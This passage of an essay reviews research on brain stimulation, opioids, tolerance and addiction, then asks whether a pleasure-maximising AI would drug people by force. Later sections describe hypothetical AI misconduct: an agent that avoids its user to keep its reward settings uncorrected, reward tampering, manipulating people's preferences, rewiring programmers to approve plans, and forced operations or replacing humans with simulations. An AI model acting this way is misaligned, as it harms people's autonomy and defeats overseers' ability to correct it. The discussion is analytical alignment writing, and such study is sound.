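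In *Electric Current Stimulates Laughter*, Fried and colleagues (1998) describe stimulating a small area on the surface of a 16-year-old girl's frontal lobe while preparing her for epilepsy surgery. A weak current made her smile and a stronger one made her laugh. She said she felt amused, which suggests that her laughter was more than a movement of the face and chest, unlike the grins of Bostrom's paralysed people. Each time, she attributed her amusement to whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the people standing around. The current seems to have added amusement to things that were not funny, which is close to Muehlhauser and Helm's idea of a gloss.

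*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, describes the most informative case, that of a 33-year-old man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. His doctor raised the voltage in steps and asked how he felt. He became happier and happier until the feeling overwhelmed him and his anxiety returned. They agreed on a lower setting at which he felt well. The next day he asked for a slightly higher one, so that he could be a bit happier over the coming weeks, and the doctor refused.

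This man did not behave as if driven by an overpowering urge. He declined the highest setting and, after a night to think about it, asked for a modest increase. His request alone doesn't show whether he liked the stimulation or only wanted it, but he also said he felt happy while the current was on. Unless we reject such reports altogether, at least one electrode produced pleasure. Berridge holds that extra dopamine doesn't normally make people feel better. If he is right, this electrode presumably did more than release dopamine.

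Rats press a lever vigorously to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, but people seem to respond to its stimulation differently. Schlaepfer, Bewernick and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, stimulated it in seven patients. During the operation the patients became noticeably more interested in their surroundings, and most were much less depressed within days. This looks more like restored motivation than bliss, although people who are less depressed usually enjoy life more as well. To separate motivation from pleasure, researchers would have to vary the current without telling patients the setting, and ask each time how pleasant they felt and how much they wanted to do things.

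An electrode's current spreads to nearby cells that can have different effects, so no single answer covers all electrodes. Olds estimated that the current in his rats excited cells at least half a millimetre from the tip. In the middle of the hypothalamus, stronger currents sometimes made rats press less, because they spread into areas where stimulation is unpleasant. In the accumbens, such a current could reach both the hotspot and the cold spot. Small distances matter in people too. A 65-year-old woman whose electrodes relieved her Parkinson's disease became suddenly and severely depressed when doctors stimulated a point two millimetres below the helpful one, and recovered when they stopped.

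Berridge and Kringelbach are therefore right that compulsive pressing is not evidence of pleasure, and they are probably right that many of the classic electrodes produced "wanting but not liking". That description is too strong as a general claim about brain stimulation.

### Whether any site gives lasting pleasure

A single patient's sincere report of euphoria shows that current can cause it in somebody, but not how often it would happen or whether the same site would work in a healthy brain. B-19 was depressed and epileptic, Portenoy's patient was in constant pain, and the man who asked for more had an anxiety disorder. Part of what such people feel may be relief, so someone with nothing to be relieved of might feel much less.

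None of these people is known to have had lasting pleasure while also being able to function well. Portenoy's patient had her device for years, but her experience was mixed and she could barely function. B-19's sessions lasted three hours. In the patients who laughed or felt euphoric during testing, the effect lasted only while the doctors kept the setting high. The rats that received continuous current for six weeks stayed fairly healthy, but their weight and food intake can't show whether they felt pleasure.

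The closest candidate for lasting pleasure from stimulation is the slightly higher setting that the man with accumbens electrodes asked for. He could evidently discuss it sensibly, and he expected it to make his next few weeks better. Because his doctor refused, nobody found out whether the extra happiness would have lasted, faded, or turned into mania. Doctors usually treat euphoria as a side effect and turn the current down, so the lack of a known site for lasting pleasure is weak evidence that there isn't one.

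## What opioid dosing does to pleasure and desire

Opioids are in some ways a better test of lasting pleasure than electrodes, because far more people have taken them, some for decades. They are also more plausibly a chemical of pleasure than dopamine is, since a tiny amount in the right part of a rat's accumbens makes sugar more pleasant to the rat. If Marcus's dopamine drip didn't work, a machine built to maximise pleasure might well try morphine next. The amount of pleasure morphine produced would depend on how people respond to a first dose and how that response changes over hundreds of doses.

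### The first dose

People who have neither pain nor an addiction often get little from an opioid. Trøstheim, Berey and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing behavioural economic demand for morphine after an acute dose*, analysed a trial in which 47 healthy volunteers were injected with morphine on one day and a dose too small to feel on another. Over the next two hours, they repeatedly rated how much they would like more of the drug right then, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). Among the 21 people with no history of childhood trauma, the median rating over the two hours was 0, the same as for the tiny dose. Among the 26 who had suffered severe abuse or neglect as children, it was 48. This group also liked the morphine more, felt more euphoric and had less nausea and dizziness.

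It isn't clear that childhood trauma explains the difference. In a study of patients who received an opioid just before surgery, those with more childhood trauma liked it less. Carlyle, de Wit and Leknes (2024) looked for a similar relationship with buprenorphine, another opioid, and found no clear effect in either direction (*Impact of childhood adversity on acute subjective effects*).

Trøstheim and colleagues also asked the volunteers to imagine buying more doses to take home. The group whose median wish for more morphine was 0 would have taken a median of 20 doses if they were free. They may have been stocking up for a future injury, because the instructions told them to imagine that they had no other painkillers. In this group, people's wish for more morphine was unrelated to how much they would buy, so a machine that used purchases to measure their desire would get it badly wrong.

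In *Opioid suppression of conditioned anticipatory brain responses to breathlessness*, Hayen, Wanigasekera and colleagues (2017) gave 19 healthy volunteers a 45-minute, low-dose infusion of remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, and an infusion of salt water on another day. During both infusions, the volunteers sometimes had to breathe in against a resistance, which made them breathless. Remifentanil made the breathlessness less unpleasant but no less intense. It also reduced activity in the amygdala and the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, when a signal warned the volunteers that the resistance was coming. The reduced unpleasantness is relief from discomfort, not intense pleasure, although a higher dose might have done more.

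A higher dose can also make people feel worse. *Revisiting dezocine for opioid use disorder* describes volunteers with little opioid experience who took the painkiller dezocine. They reported a good mood at every dose, but their ratings of dysphoria, or unpleasant feelings, rose with the dose. People with a history of heavy opioid use all liked the drug.

Some of this variation is inherited. Smith and Grisel (2026), in *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, describe an experiment in which twins received alfentanil, another short-acting opioid. Genes influenced how much people disliked the drug and how sick it made them. Liking it also ran in families, but the evidence that genes were responsible was weaker. A machine that gave everyone the same opioid infusion would therefore make some people miserable from the first day.

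### What people remember of their first opioid

Arscott, Eget and colleagues (2024), in *Substance use disorder risk assessment*, surveyed 133 people at a clinic for alcohol and opioid addiction and 126 urgent care patients. Of those at the addiction clinic, 63.7 per cent recalled feeling euphoria when they first used an opioid, compared with 9.8 per cent of the urgent care patients.

The groups also differed in ways that might explain why their first opioid felt different. Over half of the people in treatment got it from someone other than a health professional, such as a friend or relative, compared with 16 per cent of the comparison group. About 16 per cent of them started with heroin, compared with nobody in the comparison group. People in treatment were also about four times as likely to report a forced sexual experience in childhood. A pill from a friend may feel different from the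 same pill taken after an operation, and a drug that numbs distress may feel best to someone who is very distressed.

A survey of memories also cannot show that euphoria led to addiction. Years of later use may have changed how people remember the first time, and someone trying to explain an addiction may look for a dramatic start. But the memories do seem to contain some information. Smith and Grisel cite experiments in which people who recalled more euphoria from their first medical opioid also felt more euphoria when researchers later gave them morphine, and wanted more strongly to take it again.

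In *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk*, by contrast, 65 per cent of 394 people with an opioid addiction recalled their first use as uncomfortable. After they became dependent, only 13 per cent still found the drug unpleasant or felt no effect, and the rest reported pleasure. Perhaps the nausea wore off, or some of them were describing relief from withdrawal. Either way, people can become addicted to a drug they did not enjoy at first, and their enjoyment may grow before it fades.

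### A high without a measured rise in dopamine

If pleasure were dopamine release, dopamine should surge during a heroin high. Researchers have looked for this surge by injecting a slightly radioactive form of raclopride, a drug that attaches to dopamine receptors, and scanning the brain. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so when the brain releases more dopamine, the scan shows less raclopride attached.

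*Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) discusses brain-scan studies of people given opioids. In one study, people who had used heroin for about a decade received 50 milligrams intravenously. They felt a euphoric high, but their scans showed no change in dopamine in the striatum. A second study by the same group had the same result. In a third, morphine reduced raclopride binding, a sign of dopamine release, by 8 or 9 per cent in people who had used opioids before but were not dependent on them. Those with larger reductions reported less of a high.

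These results fit the view that opioids can produce liking without dopamine. They are hard to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, which requires addictive drugs to act on the dopamine system. Critics have concluded that the theory may explain addiction to cocaine but not to heroin.

Robinson and Berridge first reply that the scans are insensitive. In an earlier experiment with amphetamine, dopamine rose by 44 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in raclopride binding. If the same ratio held for morphine, an 8 per cent fall would mean dopamine rose by about 350 per cent. A rise of almost 90 per cent would reduce binding by only 2 per cent, which a small study could easily miss. But nobody knows whether the ratio for amphetamine applies to opioids.

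Their second reply is that the scans may have come too soon after opioid use. The long-term heroin users were taking methadone, an opioid used to treat addiction, and were scanned 24 hours after a dose. In animals, dopamine responses are often weak so soon after heavy use and recover later. Timing can't explain every negative result, because alfentanil also didn't raise dopamine in people who did not use drugs, and may have lowered it.

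Animal experiments use more sensitive methods, and they mostly show that opioids do raise dopamine. The usual explanation is that opioids suppress neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. But when rats injected themselves with heroin, the first injection of the day raised dopamine, while each later one briefly lowered it before it climbed back to about the same level, which is not what a simple pleasure signal would do.

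If the scans missed a rise in dopamine, the heroin users' euphoria is no longer good evidence of pleasure without such a rise. The morphine result is harder to dismiss this way, because insensitive scans alone wouldn't make people with more dopamine report less of a high. That result comes from one small study, but it gives no reason to think a machine could increase pleasure by increasing dopamine.

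### What happens when the doses continue

If a machine gives someone the same dose of morphine every day, the dose gradually has less effect, which is called *tolerance*. The person then needs more morphine to get the same pain relief or the same high.

The *opponent-process model*, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in the 1970s, explains how this could happen to pleasure. The drug has a direct pleasant effect, a. The brain responds with an unpleasant effect, b, that pulls the person's mood back towards normal. What the person feels is the difference:

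feeling = a − b

With repeated doses, *a* stays the same but *b* becomes stronger and lasts longer, so the pleasure shrinks. When the drug wears off, *a* disappears but *b* remains for a while, leaving the person feeling worse than before they first took it. This is *withdrawal*, and another dose relieves it. On this account, people start taking a drug because it feels good and continue because stopping feels bad. George Koob and his colleagues later proposed that *b* comes from stress chemicals in and around the amygdala.

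Opioids can also make people more sensitive to pain, an effect called *opioid-induced hyperalgesia*. It resembles tolerance, because in both cases a patient's usual dose no longer controls the pain. Sampaio-Cunha and Martins (2022) explain in *Knowing the Enemy Is Halfway towards Victory* that doctors can tell the two apart by changing the dose. A higher dose helps a patient with tolerance but worsens the pain of a patient with hyperalgesia, who improves on a lower dose. A machine that gave more morphine whenever a patient reported pain would therefore keep making hyperalgesia worse.

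Researchers have shown this effect clearly in rodents, but they disagree about how much it matters in people. The best human evidence comes from remifentanil given during surgery. In a combined analysis of 1,494 patients, higher doses were associated with greater sensitivity to pain from touch or pressure afterwards. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many long-term users develop the problem. In one survey, most doctors had the impression that it affected 5 per cent of their patients with chronic pain.

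### Why wanting can outlast withdrawal

The opponent-process model explains why someone in withdrawal wants heroin to relieve their distress, but not why Owen, who stopped a year ago and is long past withdrawal, still feels a pull when he passes his dealer's flat. Terry Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, but doubt that this is the main problem in addiction, because people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

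Robinson and Berridge's own theory is *incentive sensitisation*. In some people, repeated use makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to a drug and to cues for it, and this change can last for years. Because dopamine produces wanting and not liking, the person wants the drug more without enjoying it more, and may enjoy it less if they also develop tolerance. Robinson and Berridge point out that if dopamine produced pleasure, sensitised users should enjoy the drug more and need less of it, which doesn't match how people describe addiction.

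Experiments on rats give this theory some support for opioids. In one, rats received morphine for ten days and then a small test dose either 3 or 30 days later. Both times, the test dose released more dopamine in them than in rats that had not had morphine before. In another, rats previously given morphine were quicker to develop a preference for a place where they received the drug if training began 3, 10 or 21 days after their last earlier dose, but not if it began after one day. This delay fits Robinson and Berridge's explanation of the heroin scans.

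Another result distinguishes the sensitised response from pleasure. After a course of morphine, rats released more dopamine in the core of the accumbens when they tasted something pleasant or unpleasant, but their facial reactions to the tastes did not change.

In people, the evidence is less direct. One brain-imaging study found that pictures and other cues related to heroin activated the accumbens more than cues for tasty food did in heroin users, while the food cues activated it more in people who didn't use heroin. In another study, people who later relapsed showed stronger craving and a stronger accumbens response to opioid cues than those who didn't. Such scans measure brain activity in general, not dopamine, and strong responses could come from years of learning that a cue means heroin. Robinson and Berridge know of no experiment that has tested whether opioids sensitise dopamine release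 in people.

Some findings count against applying the theory to opioids. Heroin-dependent people release less dopamine than usual when they take methylphenidate, a stimulant. Mice that cannot make dopamine still come to prefer a place where they have received morphine, so not every effect of opioids on behaviour requires dopamine. Critics also point out that people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere, which suggests that the two drugs work differently. Robinson and Berridge answer that a preference for one setting doesn't explain why some users can't stop.

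The theory is plausible for opioids but unproven in people. It would be stronger if scans taken weeks after the last dose showed that heroin cues released more dopamine in people with a persistent addiction than in casual users, as Robinson and Berridge expect. Without such a test, supporters of the theory can too easily blame every negative scan on recent drug use.

### Steady doses, spaced doses and the risk of addiction

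The pattern of dosing seems to affect which change dominates, and this matters for a drip. Fragale and colleagues let some rats take fentanyl freely for six hours a day and others for only five minutes in every half hour. The second group took less fentanyl in total but worked harder for it afterwards. They were still doing so about a week later, while the first group's extra motivation disappeared after a day.

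Similar experiments with heroin are harder to interpret. Rats with brief periods of access took as much heroin as rats with constant access, or more, so their stronger motivation could have come from withdrawal. Their motivation seemed to depend on whether they took several doses in quick succession, which produced sharp peaks of the drug in the brain. A steady drip would avoid these peaks, so it might cause a lot of tolerance but comparatively little craving, at least until it was disconnected.

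Most people who try an opioid do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin do, while under 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problem use. For opioid users generally, Smith and Grisel cite figures of 13 per cent within a year and 46.6 per cent eventually. These estimates are for different groups and use different definitions of a problem. Patients, for example, usually have a medical reason to take the drug and a doctor who controls the supply.

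Even euphoria at first use needn't lead to addiction. As a rough illustration, if 4 in every 100 patients developed a problem and Arscott and colleagues' percentages applied, two or three of those four would have felt euphoria at first, as would about nine of the other 96. Only about a fifth of the patients who felt euphoria would therefore develop a problem.

These figures show that one exposure to an opioid doesn't usually create an overwhelming desire for more, though people sometimes imagine it would. They provide little evidence about the effects of giving everyone a permanent opioid drip.

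### Adding up the pleasure

A pleasure-maximiser would care about total pleasure over time, so an opioid drip that is pleasant at first could still be a poor choice. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Anna measures her pleasure in points per week, where 0 is a week that is neither good nor bad. She goes on an opioid drip whose direct effect, a, adds 10 points every week. The opposing effect, b, starts at 0 and rises each week by a fifth of the difference between a and b, so it is 2 in the second week and 3.6 in the third. Anna's pleasure is therefore 10, then 8, then 6.4, and eventually close to 0. She is too sedated to enjoy anything else. Ben has no drip, and his weeks repeat a cycle of 1, 5, 2 and 4 points, an average of 3.

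The table gives running totals for Ben, for Anna, and for two other drips, one that settles at 4 points a week instead of 0 and one that never loses its effect.

| Weeks | Ben's ordinary life | Anna's drip, fading to 0 | Drip fading to 4 | Drip without tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 29.5 | 33.7 | 40 |
| 16 | 48 | 48.6 | 93.2 | 160 |
| 20 | 60 | 49.4 | 109.7 | 200 |
| 52 | 156 | 50.0 | 238.0 | 520 |

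Anna is far ahead after a month, but Ben overtakes her in week 17 and has three times her total after a year. Over a long life, the outcome depends on whether the drip settles above or below the average of the life it replaces, and hardly at all on the height of the first peak. The drip that settles at 4 stays ahead of Ben forever, although it also loses more than half its effect.

A machine might stop the drip after a month to keep the good weeks and skip the rest. By then Anna has gained 29.5 points, but b has reached 5.9 and no a remains to offset it. If b now shrinks by a fifth each week, she loses 5.9 points in the first week of withdrawal, 4.7 in the second and 29.5 altogether. That cancels her gain, and she has missed a month of ordinary life. If b shrank faster than it had grown, she would keep part of the gain.

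The machine could also raise the dose. To keep Anna at 10 points, it would have to make the direct effect 2 points stronger every week without end, much as it would have to keep improving the juice to sustain a prediction error. This wouldn't work with real opioids, because they slow breathing and larger doses don't always bring more pleasure. Doubling the dose of dezocine from 30 to 60 milligrams, for example, did not increase euphoria in people with a history of opioid use.

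The example assumes that Anna enjoys the drug, which favours the drip. For the volunteers who didn't want any more morphine, the first week might be worth nothing. But assuming that Anna enjoys nothing else makes the drip look worse. If she kept her ordinary pleasures and the drip added to them, even a drip whose effect fades would leave her 50 points better off.

### Intense pleasure and a drug without tolerance

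Opioids give many people intense pleasure. *The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017)* reports a test in which 47 recreational drug users took 40 milligrams of oxycodone, a prescription opioid. On a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is the strongest liking, their average overall rating was 73.9, compared with 52.6 for a placebo. *Abuse Potential and Pharmacodynamic Characteristics of Oral and Intranasal Eluxadoline* describes a similar test in which oxycodone scored about 77 and people rated the idea of taking it again highly. Doubling the dose from 30 to 60 milligrams barely changed how much they liked it.

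Recreational users are unrepresentative, because people who dislike opioids rarely take them for fun. Still, these ratings covered the drug overall, not just its best moment. Injection can bring a faster high than a pill. *Understanding Heroin Overdose* reports that people's ratings of their high rose within minutes of an injection of pharmaceutical heroin and were still raised half an hour later, whereas opioids taken by mouth caused no significant change. A steady drip might never produce the rush heroin is known for, but a machine could deliver the drug in bursts.

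The case against an opioid drip therefore depends heavily on tolerance. In the example, if the drip kept its full effect, Anna would get 520 points in a year against Ben's 156, and no plausible run of good weeks would let him catch up. The research on tolerance covers only existing drugs. The opponent-process model gives some reason to expect the brain to counteract any lasting pleasure, but nobody has shown that it would do so with every possible drug, or that it would always cancel the pleasure completely.

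## Whether a pleasure-maximiser would still force drugs on people

An opioid drip whose effect faded to nothing gave less pleasure than an ordinary life, but one that kept its full effect would have given far more. What a pleasure-maximiser would do to people therefore depends on both its goal and how well its methods work.

### The five premises

The argument for forced drugging assumes a machine whose only goal is to maximise human pleasure. No experiment can refute this assumption, but it may never be true of a real machine, since the designers would have to specify felt pleasure rather than something easier to measure, such as smiling. The assumption also leaves open whether the machine maximises pleasure over the next minute or over a whole lifetime.

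Premise 2, that pleasure is the brain's reward signal, is false if the signal is dopamine. Rats with almost no dopamine still liked sugar, and raising dopamine in people with Parkinson's disease has given some of them compulsions without obvious bliss. If the signal is liking, the premise is only doubtful, because mice that could not taste sugar still learned to prefer it but may have enjoyed digesting it.

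Premise 3, that people's preferences rest on this signal, is true at most in the sense that past rewards helped form those preferences. Anna's wish for Ben to recover is about Ben, however she came to care about him.

Premise 4 is that drugs and electrodes raise the signal more than anything else does. This may well be true of dopamine. It also seems to be true of pleasure for some people for some hours, judging by recreational users' ratings of oxycodone and the few patients who reported euphoria from an electrode. Nobody has shown that it is true of total pleasure over years.

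Premise 5, that nothing in the machine's goal protects consent, follows from premise 1, because a person's refusal would count against drugging them only to the extent that being forced is unpleasant.

The argument as written therefore fails. The shorter version is harder to dismiss, because it requires only a way to raise liking above its ordinary level and keep it there.

### Six possible targets

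Designers who asked for "pleasure" might end up with a machine that maximised any of these:

| Target | What would raise it most | Would the machine drug people by force? |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary liking | Whatever feels best right now, regardless of tomorrow | Probably, if they were people who enjoy the drug |
| Lifetime liking | Today, mostly health, company and relief from pain; later, perhaps a lasting change to the brain | Not with today's drugs, but perhaps with a better method |
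| Wanting | Tempting cues, unsatisfied appetites and drugs that raise dopamine | Probably, whether or not they enjoyed anything |
| Prediction error | Rewards that improve for ever, or a drug that causes an error however well people expect it | Probably, if a drug can work as Redish described |
| The reward the machine receives in training | Control of whatever sets the number | Only if this raised the number or removed an obstacle |
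| Considered preference | Finding out what people would choose if informed, and bringing it about | No, unless it could change their preferences first and count the result |

With today's drugs, the drip story is most plausible for momentary liking. A machine that maximised pleasure over only the next hour would ignore tolerance and withdrawal, so it might well inject heroin into anyone who enjoyed it, whereas one that maximised pleasure over 50 years would also have to count the weeks when people felt bad. Both machines maximise pleasure in some sense, and most versions of the story don't specify the time period.

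### Why the machine might leave people alone

Suppose the machine adds up each person's liking over a lifetime and can draw on current neuroscience. It would not target dopamine, and it would make little use of today's opioids and electrodes, because they are poor sources of lasting pleasure.

Treating pain and depression looks like a safer way to increase pleasure than forcing drugs on people. So does helping them get sleep, good food and friends, which keep giving pleasure for decades. Forcing people onto a drip would also frighten them and their families, which the machine would have to count as a loss. With only today's methods, it might behave much like a generous health service for years.

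If people's preferences are about friends, work and the world, a drug drip would not give them what they want, and a machine whose goal was to give people what they want would have no reason to use one. The evidence about preferences is therefore a good reason not to build a pleasure-maximiser, but it doesn't change what a pleasure-maximiser would do, because its goal is pleasure rather than what people want.

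### Better methods and the price of a refusal

Brains develop tolerance to the drugs we have, but a capable machine need not use those drugs, and it could try to change how the brain responds. It might block whatever opposes a drug's pleasant effect, enlarge the hotspots, or raise the level to which a person's mood returns after good and bad events. Nobody knows whether any of this is possible. But some people are cheerful for most of their lives and function well, so a brain can evidently sustain more pleasure than the average person gets.

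If the machine found such a method, a refusal would only delay it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operation would permanently raise Ben's pleasure from 3 points a week to 10, and he says no. The terror and anger of being operated on by force would lower his total by 100 points. He would then gain 7 points every week, so he would be ahead after 15 weeks and about 18,100 points ahead after 50 years.

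The machine might still prefer to persuade him. If that took 14 weeks, he would miss 98 points of extra pleasure, slightly less than the 100 he would lose if forced. If it took 15 weeks, he would miss 105, and force would be better. If he would never agree, force would be far better. The machine could also operate while he slept and never tell him. Force would then lose him almost no pleasure, so his consent would make no difference.

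### Replacing people instead of drugging them

A powerful enough pleasure-maximiser might not drug people at all. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that maximising pleasure and creating happy lives go together only because, for now, only creatures with lives can feel pleasure. If computers could also feel pleasure, a machine could simulate a man about to propose and his girlfriend saying yes, then run that moment on a loop. This would take far less computation than simulating their whole relationship each time.

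The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the simulated minds would have any company. In online games such as *World of Warcraft*, a server has to send each player updates on every other nearby player, so crowds take a lot of computing power. A hundred people who know one another form 4,950 pairs, and each person needs some mental picture of the other 99, whereas a hundred solitary castaways need only picture trees and rocks. Even if the castaways were less happy, the machine might be able to run so many more of them that total happiness would be higher.

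Suppose the energy that keeps Ben alive could instead run 100 simulated minds at 10 points a week each. Together they would produce 1,000 points a week, compared with Ben's 3, or 10 after his operation. The machine would then have no reason to operate on him and a strong reason to take his energy.

This depends on whether a simulated mind can feel anything, which nobody knows, and on whether the machine counts it as human. A designer could restrict the goal to people with human bodies, but the machine could still breed people for pleasure, perhaps with brains that do little else. A designer could also restrict the goal to people already alive, which would bring back the question of what to do with Ben.

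A loop might result from a much smaller mistake than leaving out everything except pleasure. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It would repeat the same best day for ever. The supplement calls this implausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely be able to stop the machine before it got that far. The pleasure-maximiser is open to a similar doubt, because anyone who could specify felt pleasure exactly could probably also specify a rule against operating on people who refuse. But they would have to think of the rule and get it right before the machine was too powerful to correct.

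### Muehlhauser's case against the goal

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser used much of the same neuroscience in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* to argue about what people should ask a machine to do. The piece is aimed at anyone who thinks pleasure is the only human motive, or that a superintelligence would be safe if it maximised pleasure.

He argues in two steps, starting with a harsher version of Nozick's experience machine. Scientists offer to connect you to a device that gives you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then to launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. He reports that most people say no and begin to notice that they also want to visit Costa Rica or help the people they love.

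Because people can be wrong about their own desires, he turns to evidence from the brain. Wanting and liking have separate pathways, and experiments can change one without the other. He concludes that we desire more than pleasure, so a machine that maximised pleasure would leave out much of what we care about. He also suggests that people confuse wanting with liking because the same neurons can carry both signals. Researchers found single neurons in the ventral pallidum that carried signals for liking, wanting and learning at different moments.

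The conclusion is sensible, but the brain research supports it less than he implies, because it shows only that animals can pursue things without enjoying them. To show that people value Costa Rica for its own sake, he would need evidence about their considered preferences, which a rat's attraction to a lever associated with salt doesn't provide. The thought experiment supports the conclusion more strongly, though its result could partly reflect a dislike of being alone in space.

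One commenter replied that people only claim to want travel and companionship, and more plausibly want a dopamine hit on top of the pleasure. The commenter thought a proper machine would therefore stimulate wanting as well as liking, and perhaps learning too. A machine could do this, and the person in it would enjoy the experience, crave it, come to value it and presumably never ask to leave. But it doesn't follow that they wanted stimulation beforehand. Similarly, if a machine altered Anna's brain so that she no longer cared whether Ben recovered, that wouldn't show that she had never cared.

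Another commenter worried that people would repeat the mistake in a more sophisticated form, by telling the machine to "maximize neural correlates of wanting". The table of targets suggests that this would be worse than maximising pleasure, since people could spend their lives craving things without enjoying any of them.

### Tampering with preferences

Perhaps designers should tell the machine to satisfy people's preferences instead of maximising brain signals, but this works only if they also specify which preferences count, because a machine can satisfy people by changing what they prefer.

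*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a simple game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One switch sets whether each rock is worth +1 or −1, and a second switch does the same for diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the switches initially reward rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the switches. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will instead set both switches to +1 and collect everything.

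The proposed remedy is to make the agent judge every plan by the settings it has when it makes the plan. It then gains nothing directly by flipping a switch, because the new setting doesn't affect how it scores the future. Likewise, if a machine judged the drip by Ben's preferences today, making him love it tomorrow would not raise the drip's score.

One version of this agent predicts that it will follow different settings if somebody changes them, so it protects its current ones. In the game, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The other version plans as if it would control all its future actions whatever happened to the switches. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

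One assumption Everitt and colleagues state for these results is that the settings can't directly affect the rest of the world. This is a problem if the settings are a person's preferences, because people act on what they prefer. If Ben wants a quiet village today but might vote next year to build an airport there, a machine serving his present preference has a reason to stop him from changing his mind.

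*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of case. In one example, a machine can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one +100. If the machine adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Forcing someone onto a drip that changes their preferences has the same structure, with one terrible day followed by years of approval.

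If the machine uses Bob's initial preferences throughout, it leaves him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracies when it starts, it will keep him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have grown out of it. Similarly, a machine that started while Owen was still using heroin and wanted only more of it might keep him using it. This is one reason to aim at considered preferences rather than whatever people want when the machine starts.

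A machine that follows a person's initial preferences can also make that person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. The machine would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

They compare eight possible goals and find a flaw in each. Some reward the machine for influencing people in ways they may not want, and others make the machine so cautious that it often does nothing. The most cautious goal allows a plan only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This would rule out a forced drip, since Ben as he is now would object. It would also rule out a lot of help, because the possible versions of a person disagree about so much.

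These problems are serious, but a machine that serves the preferences people have now would be unlikely to force drugs on them. Almost everyone would refuse, and if they later came to approve, that wouldn't count towards the machine's goal. It might still steer people's lives in ways they would come to regret.

### Whether so clever a machine could be so wrong

Loosemore (2014) thinks the scenario is inconsistent. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable, he argues, would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. If it proposed the drip, its programmers would tell it that the plan conflicts with what they intended, and the rest of humanity would protest. It could ignore this evidence only if its designers had built it to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine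 of Logical Infallibility".

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore adds that such a machine would surely have ignored other inconvenient evidence while it was developing, so it could never have become so intelligent. He blames the scenario on an outdated picture of AI as a logic engine with one explicit goal. He thinks human minds satisfy very many weak constraints at once, so no single badly worded goal can control them, and he expects successful machines to work the same way.

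Loosemore also discusses a proposed safeguard that requires the machine to check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that the machine might rewire their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before checking whether they approved. He argues that it would do so only if its designers had ranked efficiency above the check, and they could easily rank efficiency lower.

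His critics answer that he confuses knowing what people meant with caring about it. In one commenter's example, programmers want a formula for benevolence, B002, but mistakenly write a different one, B001. A superintelligent machine would fully understand the difference and still maximise B001, because it is programmed to do so. The commenter sees no reason why it would rewrite itself to maximise B002.

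Loosemore replied that he was using "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and that his paper was about the mismatch between that sense and the code. Another commenter then accused him of using the word in two senses. If "benevolence" means whatever the code defines it to mean, the commenter argued, a machine that forces people onto a drip may be right to call the drip benevolent. If the word has its ordinary meaning, the machine's actions don't show that it has any view about benevolence. Loosemore called this comment incoherent and pedantic, and declined to answer it in detail.

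The critics are right about the pleasure-maximiser. When programmers say that they didn't intend the drip, they give the machine information about their intentions. Its reasoning about pleasure may still contain no mistake, so admitting that it is fallible needn't change the plan. In the comment thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore later defines the doctrine as sticking to the literal reading of a goal despite strong evidence that the reading is wrong. This definition obscures the point, because if the literal goal is the machine's actual goal and not its guess at somebody else's, the evidence doesn't show that the machine has made a mistake about its goal.

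Loosemore's argument applies better to a machine whose goal is to do whatever its programmers meant by "make people happy". The programmers' protests would be excellent evidence that it had misunderstood, and a clever machine would stop. He is also right that nobody has to build a machine with a single crude goal. And his point about evidence counts against the literal dopamine drip, since dopamine doesn't reliably produce pleasure and a machine built to maximise pleasure would need to take that into account.

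### Those who would accept engineered bliss

Some people would not call the outcome a failure. *Hedonistic utilitarians* think that how good the world is depends only on its total pleasure minus its total pain. On this view, if engineered minds contain far more pleasure than ordinary lives do, a world full of them is better, even if it contains nothing we would recognise as a life.

Defenders of this view have reasons to distrust our horror at such a world. They can argue that friendship and knowledge matter only because of how they make people feel, so a mind that feels better without them lacks nothing of value. People are also attached to whatever they are used to. Smart admitted that he and others would be quite content once they had become electrode operators. Utilitarians already reject the ordinary moral view that someone may let five people die to avoid doing harm themselves, and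 they could regard our fondness for human lives as a similar mistake.

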